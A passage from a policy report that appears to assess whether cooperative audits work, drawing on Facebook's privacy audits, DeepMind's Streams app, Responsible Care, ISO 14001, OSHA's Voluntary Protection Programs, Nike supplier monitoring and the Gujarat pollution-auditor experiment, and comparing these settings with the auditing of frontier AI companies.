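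None of this shows whether the audited toolmakers made the changes they promised. The ICO spoke to organisations other than those it had audited, named no employers or tools, and did not look at what happened to candidates. A toolmaker could have made every promised change while its customers went on using the product carelessly. The law also changed in February 2026, when Parliament's reforms took effect and allowed employers to automate hiring decisions on more grounds, provided that they keep safeguards such as a candidate's right to challenge the result. A practice that the auditors criticised in 2024 might therefore have become lawful without anyone changing it.

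All 16 employers agreed to act on the ICO's recommendations. The ICO asked each for further information to show it was doing so and, according to its *Next steps*, set them a date for the improvements. This is firmer than its published follow-up of the toolmakers. The ICO also plans new guidance on automated decisions and on recruitment, but its plans don't include a second audit of the toolmakers.

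The ICO has gone further where it can check a practice without asking anyone. After it reviewed how Britain's 200 most popular websites used cookies, the small files that track visitors, 52 changed their approach to comply with the law. It then extended the review to the top 1,000. In its *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26* (2026), the ICO said it was about to start monitoring the most visited sites automatically to make sure the improvement lasted. Hiring tools are harder to check from outside, but the ICO could ask their makers to let it run the same test applications through them every year. In early 2026, it was still working from written answers to the questions it had put to developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots.

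## What became of audit findings that large technology companies accepted?

Outsiders cannot follow the recruitment toolmakers for long, because the audits are recent and the companies are anonymous. Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) is much easier to follow. The Irish data regulator audited it with its cooperation in 2011, a US settlement required it to hire privacy assessors from 2012, and a US government lawsuit in 2019 quoted internal documents from the years in between. These audits show how a company can satisfy its auditors while the problem the auditors found continues. They can't show how often audits fail, because they are famous only for the scandal that followed.

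### The Irish audit of Facebook

Facebook's Irish subsidiary was responsible for every user outside the United States and Canada, which made Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner one of the company's most important regulators. In 2011 the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained to the commissioner about the data that Facebook gave to outside apps. When someone installed a quiz or a game, its developer could also collect data about that person's friends, including their birthdays, photos, work histories and "likes", without asking the friends.

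The Irish Data Protection Commissioner audited Facebook Ireland from October to December 2011. The resulting report, *Facebook Ireland Ltd* (2011), praised the company's "positive approach" and noted that it had committed either to make further improvements or "to consider positively" doing so. The Register (2011) reported that Facebook was "batting back" several recommendations. On photo-tagging, for example, Facebook said only that it would "examine the broader implications" when the auditors returned. When they did, the regulator decided not to require Facebook to let users stop others from tagging them, because users could already delete the tags.

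The auditors made two criticisms of Facebook's handling of apps that later proved important. They did not think Facebook could keep users' data secure by relying on developers to follow its rules, and they expected it to do more. They also found that users could most easily keep their data from their friends' apps by turning off apps altogether, which meant they could not use any themselves.

The regulator's officials spent six days at Facebook's Dublin office in May and July 2012 checking its progress, according to an article by Jain. The regulator published its review on 21 September. *Facebook faces 100,000 euro fine in Ireland* (Stack, 2012) reported that Facebook had fully implemented most of the recommendations and had four weeks to deal with the rest. The Sociable, a technology news site, reproduced the review's verdicts. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties,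 Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), which Facebook settled, describes what happened to apps afterwards.

| What the auditors wanted in 2011 | Verdict in September 2012 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| More protection than developers' promises to follow the rules | "Satisfactory response" | Facebook generally gave developers access without screening them |
| A way to keep data from friends' apps without giving up apps | Facebook "should re-examine" this | Most developers lost access to friends' data by April 2015, but some kept it until June 2018 |
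| A tool to check that links to apps' privacy policies worked | Not yet running, because of bugs | Facebook checked the links automatically but did not review the policies |
| Better consent for face recognition | Implemented, with existing EU face templates to be deleted by 15 October | Facebook offered the feature in the EU again in 2018, for users to switch on |

The privacy-policy links are a small example of ritual compliance. Users learn very little from a working link if it leads to a policy that lets the developer do as it likes. The verdict on developers' promises was also weaker than it sounds, because a company's response can be satisfactory even when the outcome for its users is poor.

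Facebook never accepted the regulator's main objection. In The Irish Times' *2,000 EU internet connections ‘linked to US data scandal’*, a spokesman said the regulator's assessment was that collecting friends' profiles and likes "could not be justified". Irish Legal News' *Facebook resisted Irish data protection clampdown in 2011* quotes the company's defence that the data improved people's experience of apps and that its policy banned developers from selling the data without consent. The published review nevertheless reduced the regulator's demand to a request that Facebook re-examine the choices it gave users.

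Facebook eventually closed the access. By August 2013 it had decided internally that users should not be able to share the data of friends who had shown no interest in an app. It announced the change in April 2014 but gave existing apps another year without telling users. After April 2015 it privately let more than two dozen developers keep the access, some of them for years. The last of this access ended six and a half years after the first audit report.

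The audit may have contributed to that decision, but Facebook had other reasons. Its 2013 survey showed that users worried about sharing data with apps. When The Irish Times asked whether regulatory pressure or a routine software update explained the change, the regulator said only that data protection required an "iterative approach".

In the meantime, the auditors' warning about developers had come true. In 2014 a personality test collected data about its users and their friends, and its developer sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, for use by Donald Trump's presidential campaign. About 270,000 people had downloaded the test. The number of people whose data it harvested was 87 million, according to EPIC (2018), a US privacy campaign group. That gives:

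87,000,000 / 270,000 ≈ 320 people for each download

The sale broke Facebook's rules, but by then the developer already had the data.

The Irish regulator does not deserve all the blame for the affair. Most of the 87 million people were Americans, outside its remit, and fewer than 2,000 of the downloads came from internet addresses in the EU. If the regulator had ordered Facebook to cut off friends' data in 2012, Facebook might have done so only for users in Europe, as it did with face recognition, but those users would still have benefited. The Journal's *Data Commissioner 'actively supervising Facebook’s progress in cleaning up its act'* (2018) reported that up to 45,000 Irish profiles may have been affected.

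The best evidence that the audit had an effect is Facebook's change to face recognition. The auditors had asked for better consent, and Facebook went further by switching the feature off for new users in the EU and agreeing to delete existing users' face templates. EDRi's *Facebook gives up its face recognition feature in EU* reported that the company intended to bring the feature back, but the commissioner, Billy Hawkes, said it could return only with an agreed method of obtaining consent. The change did not apply to users in the United States and Canada. The audit also led to smaller improvements, such as clearer privacy controls and limits on how long Facebook kept records of the adverts people clicked.

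The maximum fine cannot have been much of a threat. It was €100,000, about what Facebook was earning every minute by 2018. Facebook's concessions on face recognition therefore suggest that cooperation can produce a real change without a serious penalty. Cooperation produced much less change in access to friends' data, which apps depended on and which Facebook was prepared to defend as lawful.

An agreed audit can also make a regulator overconfident. The Irish Times' *Austrian anti-Facebook campaigner critical of Irish DPC’s position* quotes Hawkes citing his "two detailed audits" as grounds for believing that Facebook complied with the law. Schrems's group had already published a long reply calling many of the company's claims "false or at least not credible". Hawkes complained that the group's accusations were too general to act on, which may have been fair, but the group was right to keep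 worrying about friends' data.

### The assessments that a US settlement required

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had charged Facebook with deceiving users over the same practice. People could choose to share information only with friends, but Facebook still passed it to the developers of apps those friends used. Facebook settled, and the FTC's order became final in August 2012. The order required the company to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years. Although Facebook had agreed to the settlement, it could not refuse the assessments once the order was in force.

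In May 2012, according to FTC (2019), Facebook added a notice to its main privacy page warning users that their friends' apps could receive their information. Facebook removed this improvement about seven months later, four months after the order became final, although it was still sharing the data. The notice was an easy change to a single page, and the company's most senior lawyer had signed the order.

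The first assessment, in April 2013, was favourable. Erin Egan, Facebook's chief privacy officer for policy, welcomed it as confirmation that the company's controls were "working as intended" (The Journal, 2013). Facebook did not publish the full 79-page report.

The accounting firm PwC later assessed the two years to 11 February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". That wording came from the order, which required the assessor to certify it. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) reports that Facebook had learned of the sale of user data to Cambridge Analytica in late 2015, midway through PwC's assessment period. Facebook was also still giving selected developers private access to friends' data throughout those two years.

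PwC may not have known about Cambridge Analytica. 9to5Mac reported in 2018 that it was unclear whether Facebook had told the firm or was even required to. The US Department of Justice alleged that Facebook had concealed from its assessor that its punishment of developers who broke its rules depended partly on how much money they brought in. In 2013, the company considered asking apps that spent at least $250,000 on mobile advertising to confirm that they needed the data they were taking, while cutting off apps that spent less. An assessor who read only the written rules would have thought that they applied equally to all developers.

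Facebook's own staff had found the problem in September 2013, when they examined the activity of a set of apps over 30 days and saw that the apps had made hundreds of millions of requests for data. One app made more than 450 million, about 33 times its number of monthly users. An employee remarked that "we are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason". An outside assessor with the same records could have picked 100 apps and compared the data each took with the data it needed, though an assessor paid by the company has some reason not to look too closely.

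FTC staff had doubts about the assessments well before the scandal. In emails that EPIC (2018) obtained through a lawsuit, they objected that PwC's 2015 report did not establish how Facebook had dealt with the privacy effects of buying other companies. They raised similar concerns about the 2017 report. These doubts did not concern friends' data, but they should have made the FTC less willing to rely on the assessor's overall verdict.

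The government brought its case in July 2019, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about a month's revenue. According to the FTC, the new settlement required the assessor to gather its own facts, take samples and carry out tests rather than rely mainly on what managers told it. It also barred Facebook from misleading the assessor. The assessor would report every quarter to an independent privacy committee of the board, and the FTC could remove the assessor. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify personally each quarter that the company was complying with the privacy programme the settlement required, and he faced civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate.

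These rules addressed the failures of the earlier assessments but left Facebook with the same reasons to collect data. Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, attributed the violations directly to the company's advertising business, which made money by tracking users' activity. If he was right, a better assessor would find more problems, but the company would keep creating them.

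The new assessor found more problems, identifying several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, according to the FTC's *FB FAQ* (2023). In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied with the new order and proposed banning the company from making money from the data of users under 18. Meta's head of communications called the action a "political stunt" and promised to fight it, according to JD Supra (2023).

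The assessor probably did better partly because it had to run its own tests, but the new order also required more of Facebook, so there were more ways to fall short. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the gaps were. WSGR Data Advisor's *Round Three FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices* (2023) notes that the FTC redacted so much of the public document that it is not clear what the assessor found. Still, Facebook had received favourable reports under the first order, and under the new one the regulator could use the assessor's criticisms against it.

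### DeepMind's hospital app

Organisations sometimes do what they agreed to do, though Facebook's record suggests otherwise. In 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to kidney injury. In July 2017 the ICO found that the trust had broken data protection law, partly because it had not told patients enough about this use of their records. The trust signed an undertaking to correct the failings and commission an audit.

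The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in June 2018 that the trust was using Streams lawfully. The ICO followed the trust's work to the end, which took two years, and said publicly in July 2019 that the trust had completed the actions it had promised. It has not done this for any named maker of hiring tools. Google announced in 2021 that it was retiring the app, so nobody can say how long the improvements would have lasted.

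DeepMind had also set up its own panel of independent reviewers in 2016 to scrutinise its health work. The reviewers could publish their findings, and they produced annual reports in 2017 and 2018. This was unusually open for a technology company, and no regulator had required it. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the panel came to an end. Patients lost these reviewers just as new management was about to take over the app, when an outside check would have been especially useful. The Royal Free could not end its obligations in the same way, because it had made its promises to a regulator.

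## Do cooperative programmes in other industries improve results?

Thousands of companies have joined cooperative programmes in other industries while their competitors stayed out, so researchers can compare the two groups over many years. Joining usually involves more than agreeing to one audit. A company promises to manage a hazard in a certain way and accepts some form of checking, which may be only a questionnaire it fills in about itself. Because joining is voluntary, these studies face the same selection effect as any study of consensual audits.

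### Responsible Care

An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result.

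The codes required members to keep reducing waste but did not specify an amount. A company could in principle have complied by using less office paper. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members cut their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions reports that plants file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They also adjusted for each plant's size and line of business.

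Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully say that they were polluting less. But non-members were responsible for most of the acceleration. After 1990, their yearly rate of improvement rose by 10.8 percentage points. The change for members was 9.1 points smaller:

10.8 − 9.1 = 1.7 percentage points

The selection effect was unusual because the firms that joined Responsible Care polluted more than others of their size and type. King and Lenox therefore also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference between joiners and the rest. Members still seemed to do slightly worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This method is also weak, since it relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the study. King and Lenox had good evidence that membership did not help, but much less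 evidence that it did harm.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tackled selection differently. They looked for factors that would push a company to join without directly changing pollution at the plant being studied, such as the situation of the company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member's plant even though nobody in Louisiana had pressed for it. By comparing such plants with similar ones outside the programme, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline.

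This method would mislead if Dow used what it learned from cleaning up in New Jersey to clean up in Louisiana. The size of the estimate is also uncertain. An earlier version of the work, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average effect on pollution relative to plant size in most tests, and an increase of 7–9% in a few. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution.

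King and Lenox suggest that a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution because the programme hid the worst polluters. When every member carries the same badge, neighbours and campaigners find it harder to pick those companies out and put pressure on them. The worry about audit-washing is much the same.

Responsible Care did better on accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents that plants had to report because they killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Using a method similar to the one in their pollution study, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they simply matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents, which still favours the programme. One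 possible reason for the better result on accidents is that an explosion badly damages the company that causes it, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people, so companies would have more reason of their own to follow good advice about preventing explosions.

### What outside certification added

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes how the trade association added third-party certification to a programme that nobody had been checking. The association announced the change in 2002, launched certification in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to pass. Accredited outside firms audited each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years.

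Two later studies compared members with other chemical companies before and after the change. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, particularly for accidents, which are rare, but their results suggest that outside auditors did not greatly improve the programme.

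The auditors checked that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. They did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company could pass with a well-run system and modest goals. The auditors also had less to add as regulation expanded. According to the 2013 paper, government rules covered 13% of the original Responsible Care activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

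### ISO 14001

The association modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, an environmental standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, assign responsibility for them and plan how to correct problems. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility in the early years. Facilities with poor records can join, and they don't have to show that their results have improved, but an auditor returns every year.

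The best-known favourable study is Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005). It covered 3,709 US facilities that were major sources of air pollution, 151 of which had certificates by the end of 2001. Potoski and Prakash measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as breaking clean air rules. This is a better measure than a company's own account because regulators decide who goes on the list.

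On average, certified facilities spent 11.4% of the time in breach and the others 12.5%, a gap of about one percentage point. Potoski and Prakash then adjusted the comparison for each facility's chance of joining, which they predicted from its size, emissions, past breaches, inspections and neighbourhood. The estimated reduction in time in breach grew to about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year.

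Most of that estimate therefore comes from the adjustment. It implies that without certificates these facilities would have been in breach much more often than the rest:

11.4% + 7% ≈ 18%

This is plausible, since facilities with middling records and frequent inspections were the most likely to join. But the result depends on the adjustment being right. Potoski and Prakash assumed that a plant's emissions affected whether it joined but did not directly affect whether it broke the rules, because the rules mostly concern equipment and paperwork. But a badly managed plant might easily both pollute more and neglect its paperwork. They report that the result did not depend on this assumption, and other statistical models gave similar answers. They could not see which other voluntary programmes the facilities had joined, though, so some of the improvement attributed to ISO 14001 may be due to those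 programmes.

Their companion study, *Covenants with weak swords*, found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than other facilities. But according to the 2013 review of this research by Vidovic and colleagues, a study by King and others found no link between certification and lower emissions, though certification did show outsiders that a company was working on its management system.

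If ISO 14001 works, a certificate modelled on it may have done so little for Responsible Care partly because the two programmes reached different companies. ISO 14001 facilities chose to pay for an outside audit, while Responsible Care members had to accept one to stay in their trade association. Managers who ask for an audit probably intend to use the findings. If so, some of the apparent benefit of ISO 14001 comes from their willingness to act, and a regulator would not reproduce that part by pushing every company to get a certificate.

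The outcomes also differed. Potoski and Prakash suggest that a management system mainly helps companies that break rules through ignorance, by revealing problems before they become violations. It is less useful to a company that knows exactly what it emits and complies with the law.

### The Voluntary Protection Programs

The Voluntary Protection Programs for workplace safety have much stricter entry conditions. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set them up in 1982 for worksites with exemplary safety systems. To enter, a site must have an injury rate below its industry's average and no recent wilful violations. A team of three to five people then inspects it for about four days. In return, OSHA exempts members from routine inspections but still investigates deaths, serious injuries and complaints.

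In OSHA's *Annual Evaluation of Calendar Year 2024 Injury and Illness Rates*, 1,006 member sites outside construction had injury rates 53% below their industries' averages, and OSHA estimated that they had avoided 3,605 injuries. These figures don't show that membership reduces injuries, because the programme admits only sites with low injury rates.

In *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that OSHA had never compared members with similar sites outside the programme. GAO dismissed the one evaluation OSHA had commissioned, a Gallup survey of members that only 34% completed. The injury figures were also unreliable. In 35% of the cases GAO could compare, the site's reported injury rate differed from the one OSHA's inspectors had noted. One site had reported no injuries for a year in which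 inspectors found 1.7 per 100 workers. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's targets to press them not to report injuries.

OSHA rarely removed a site that no longer deserved its place. Workers had died at 30 member sites between January 2003 and August 2008:

| What happened to the site | Number of sites |
|---|---|
| Stayed in until its next scheduled review | 17 |
| Placed on one-year conditional status | 5 |
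| Withdrew voluntarily | 5 |
| Still awaiting a decision | 3 |

One of the sites that stayed had three fatal accidents. Another kept the programme's top "Star" rating after inspectors found seven serious violations connected with a death. A death does not prove that a site's safety system is bad, since even a careful employer can have an accident. But OSHA's programme files held no record of how its staff had decided to keep these sites. OSHA was also under pressure to expand the programme. It had set its regional offices targets for new members, and the number of sites had more than doubled in five years.

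OSHA generally accepted GAO's recommendations, and within three months its acting head had ordered changes, which Barab (2009) set out for regional managers in *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*. Four years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found that OSHA's controls were still not sufficient to keep out sites that fell short of the programme's standards. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA's VPP controls are insufficient*, 13% of members had stayed in the programme despite above-average injury rates or citations for breaking safety rules. OSHA's policy let sites with high injury rates remain for up to six years.

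The programme may still do some good. EHS Today's *VPPPA Supports GAO Recommendations for VPP* (2009) reports that GAO was more positive in 2004, when employers and workers at nine worksites told it that injuries had fallen and relations with OSHA had improved. In 2009 some workers told GAO that hazards they had complained about for years were finally fixed because of membership, much as Braithwaite's mine safety directors had used inspectors to get their way. OSHA revised the programme in June 2026. J. J. Keller's *OSHA updates VPP policy* (2026) reports that the programme now requires seven elements of a safety system and has a new "Elite" tier for sites that have held Star status for at least 15 years. Long membership is weaker evidence of safety because OSHA has been slow to remove unsafe members.

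### Buyers' audits of factories

The strongest evidence for cooperation comes from clothing and shoe factories. Big brands began auditing their suppliers in the 1990s after scandals over sweatshops. A supplier can refuse an audit, but it will probably lose the brand's orders if it does.

The political scientist Richard Locke persuaded Nike to share its audit records. In *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (2007), Locke, Fei Qin and Alberto Brause analysed audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries and found that monitoring alone had achieved little. Conditions improved more where Nike also helped suppliers schedule their work and raise quality. Factories often broke the limits on working hours because they planned badly or because buyers changed orders at the last minute, problems that another inspection could not fix.

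Audit scores could also hide large differences in working conditions, which a study that relied on the scores would miss. Locke and Monica Romis compared two Mexican garment factories that had received similar scores from Nike. Workers at one factory earned more, did less overtime and had more say in how they did their jobs.

Greg Distelhorst, Jens Hainmueller and Locke later tested the case for practical help more rigorously in *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017). Nike had been teaching its clothing suppliers "lean" manufacturing, which relies on skilled teams of workers to spot defects and reduce waste. The three researchers followed more than 300 factories in 11 developing countries and compared changes at those that adopted the method with changes at those that did not. Violations of labour standards, mainly on pay and working hours, fell by 15 percentage points, but health and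 safety did not improve.

Comparing changes removes the effect of any lasting difference between the two groups, such as better managers. The comparison would still mislead if factories adopted lean manufacturing just as they were improving for other reasons, or if Nike's auditors were more lenient with factories in Nike's own programme. But either bias should also have raised health and safety grades, which did not rise. The more likely explanation is that a factory that depends on trained workers improves their pay and hours to keep them. It has less reason to improve fire exits, which do not help production, and the programme left those much as they were.

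Locke's research supports cooperation that involves much more than sending a supplier recommendations and asking whether it accepts them. Nike's staff spent time in the factories and changed how the factories worked. The ICO's hiring-tool auditors also gave advice, but the ICO did not describe anything on this scale.

### Cooperative tax compliance

Tax authorities have tried cooperation with some of the largest and best-advised companies in the world. In 2005 the Dutch tax administration began signing agreements with large companies under a scheme called horizontal monitoring. The company tells the authority about doubtful tax positions early and keeps reliable internal controls. In exchange, it gets quick answers and fewer audits later. Both sides save time, and the company can settle a dispute before it files its return instead of years later.

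It is much harder to tell whether companies pay more of the tax they owe. A committee under the tax scholar Leo Stevens reviewed the scheme in 2012 and supported it, but found little hard evidence of its effect on compliance. The authority looks for companies that are open and well organised before it signs an agreement, so their good records afterwards are weak evidence that the scheme works. Also, nobody can directly observe how much tax a multinational should have paid. If a company in the scheme discloses twice as many doubtful positions as before, it may have become more honest or more aggressive in its tax planning. Auditing a random sample of companies inside and outside the scheme equally thoroughly would be a better test, but it would break the promise of lighter checks that made the companies join.

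### Why the results conflict

| Programme | Entry condition | Who checks | Removal of members | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, early years | Membership of the trade association | The company itself | Allowed, never used | Pollution no better or worse, fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care, certified | The same | Outside auditors, every three years | Rule unchanged | No detectable extra effect |
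| ISO 14001 | A management system, even with a poor record | Outside auditors, every year | No clear penalty | About seven points less time in breach |
| Voluntary Protection Programs | Low injury rates and an inspection | OSHA, every three to five years for Star sites | Allowed, rarely used | No reliable estimate |
| Nike's suppliers | A supply contract | The buyer | Loss of orders | Little from monitoring alone, 15 points fewer violations with lean methods |
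| Dutch tax agreements | The authority's confidence in the company | The tax authority | Either side can withdraw | No reliable estimate |

Strict entry conditions make a programme's members look good, but they explain less of the improvement than one might expect, because a site that is already exemplary has little left to improve. Potoski and Prakash found a somewhat larger benefit across all the facilities they studied than among those with perfect records, which suggests that programmes achieve more when they admit companies with problems.

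Checking matters, but its effect depends on what the auditor checks. Responsible Care's auditors looked at management systems and found them in place, with no visible effect on emissions. These programmes expelled members so seldom that the studies cannot show how well expulsion works. King and Lenox concluded that programmes probably need penalties and "informed outsiders" to apply them. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King also lists an outside threat and impartial checks among the features that effective programmes share.

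The clearest successes came where the company itself gained from the improvement. A chemical company loses money when a plant explodes, a facility that stays within clean air rules avoids penalties, and a lean factory needs to keep its trained workers. The early Responsible Care programme failed on routine pollution, which mostly hurts people outside the company. The emissions cuts at ISO 14001 facilities are an exception, unless they also reflect which companies chose to join. This pattern is inferred from a handful of studies, but it fits the sceptics' expectation that companies will agree to everything and then make only the changes that benefit them.

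### Which of these settings resemble frontier AI?

Frontier AI has far fewer companies than any of these programmes. The closest match in size is American nuclear power, whose operators have policed one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations since the Three Mile Island accident. King and Lenox cite research in which Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. They point out that regulation had softened competition between the operators, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was ready to punish any that cheated. The institute twice passed its assessments to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel similarly found that companies were more likely to keep promises to police themselves when regulators watched them closely. AI companies compete much harder than the nuclear operators, and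 it is far less settled which government body would fill the commission's role.

A programme is also harder to evaluate when an industry has few firms. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that in concentrated industries nearly all firms tend to join at the same time, which leaves researchers without a comparison group. The same problem would arise if all the leading AI companies hired auditors by the same deadline.

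The hazards of AI resemble chemical accidents more than chemical pollution. Plants report their emissions every year in pounds, and King and Lenox doubted that anyone could repeat their study in most other industries. Nobody has a similar measure of how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon. Serious chemical accidents are so rare that researchers needed thousands of plants to detect an effect, and half a dozen AI companies might go years without a disaster whether their precautions were good or bad. An auditor therefore has to look at precautions and near misses, which a company can make look good more easily than a count of deaths.

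AI also changes too quickly for these programmes' timetables. A chemical plant may run much the same process for years, so a three-year certificate can stay fairly accurate. An AI company may replace its main model several times in that period, and an audit of the old model is weak evidence about the new one.

Clothing factories are a poor match for AI companies in most respects. Nike knew more about production than many of its suppliers did and could take its orders elsewhere. AI companies usually know more about their models than the people who test them, so an evaluator has less to teach them, though a specialist in biological weapons or cyberattacks may still find a danger that the developer missed. Multinational taxpayers are a closer match here, because they also understand their own affairs better than the officials who check them. But a tax authority that loses confidence in a company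 can use its legal powers to examine the accounts, while most AI evaluators would still need the company's permission to look further.

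## Does it matter who chooses, pays and edits the auditor?

An evaluator that needs a company's permission to look further has a reason to keep the company happy, and a stronger one if the company also pays it. In most industries the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, which is known as the auditee-pays model. Defenders of this model argue that auditors depend on their reputations, so lying for one client would be foolish. The best test of this argument is a field experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, India.

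### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

From 1996, Gujarat's High Court required yearly environmental audits of the plants most likely to pollute. A plant that did not submit an audit could lose its water and electricity, but each plant picked and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, sampled the wastewater and the boiler smoke, and sent the results to the plant and the state regulator.

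As safeguards, every audit team needed four qualified members, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor that filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, and a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for two years. They randomly assigned half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

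| | Old system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Who checks the readings | Hardly anyone | Independent engineers, for a random 20% |
| What the auditor earns for accuracy | Nothing extra | A bonus, in the second year only |

The bonus depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee the same:

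(50% × 52,500) + (25% × 40,000) + (25% × 35,000) = 45,000 rupees

To find out how much the plants really polluted, engineers from independent colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the experiment they also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors had no warning that anyone would check their work. The two sets of readings for particulates, the soot and dust from the boilers, were very different at those plants:

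| Particulate readings under the old system | Auditors | Independent engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
| Well below it | 20% | 22% |

The auditors were probably inventing figures low enough to pass and high enough not to attract attention. If plants had been carefully running their boilers to stay legal, the engineers would also have found a cluster of readings just under the limit, but they did not. Across all the pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

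The new rules cut these false passes by about 80%, but some cheating continued. Auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, against 14% for the engineers. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they passed readings 18 percentage points less often at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The same firms were more honest when their clients could not choose them, so the false passes under the old system were not simply the result of it attracting dishonest firms.

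About six months after the last audit visit, plants under the new rules were polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The reduction was mainly in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. For a common measure of organic waste in water, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre, so a fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams per litre, or about twice the legal limit of 30.

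The estimate of 0.21 depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution and many remained over the limit. An honest report put these plants at the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened a plant with closure or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10% where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

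### Which part of the package did the work?

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, so the experiment shows only that the package worked. The evidence about its parts is weaker. Auditors under the new rules were already reporting more pollution in the first year, before accuracy affected their pay. When the accuracy bonus started, their reported readings rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations, although the plants' pollution had been falling. This suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time.

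Spot checks probably helped too. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised they could be checked there as well. Higher pay alone is a poor explanation, because a firm working under both systems had the extra income whichever plant it was auditing, yet was more honest only at some of them.

Each change also makes up for a weakness in the others. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor exposed as lenient by a spot check might gain customers as a result. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. And an auditor paid less than it costs to take the samples would have a reason to skip them, whoever assigned it.

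A rough calculation shows why spot checks need consequences. An auditor saved about 20,000 rupees by making up its readings instead of collecting and analysing samples. If it faced a 20% chance of a check that was certain to expose it, honesty would pay only if:

20% × (loss if caught) > 20,000 rupees

The auditor would have to lose more than 100,000 rupees, which is over two audit fees, so withholding the fee for one bad audit would not be enough. The auditor would also have to expect to lose future work.

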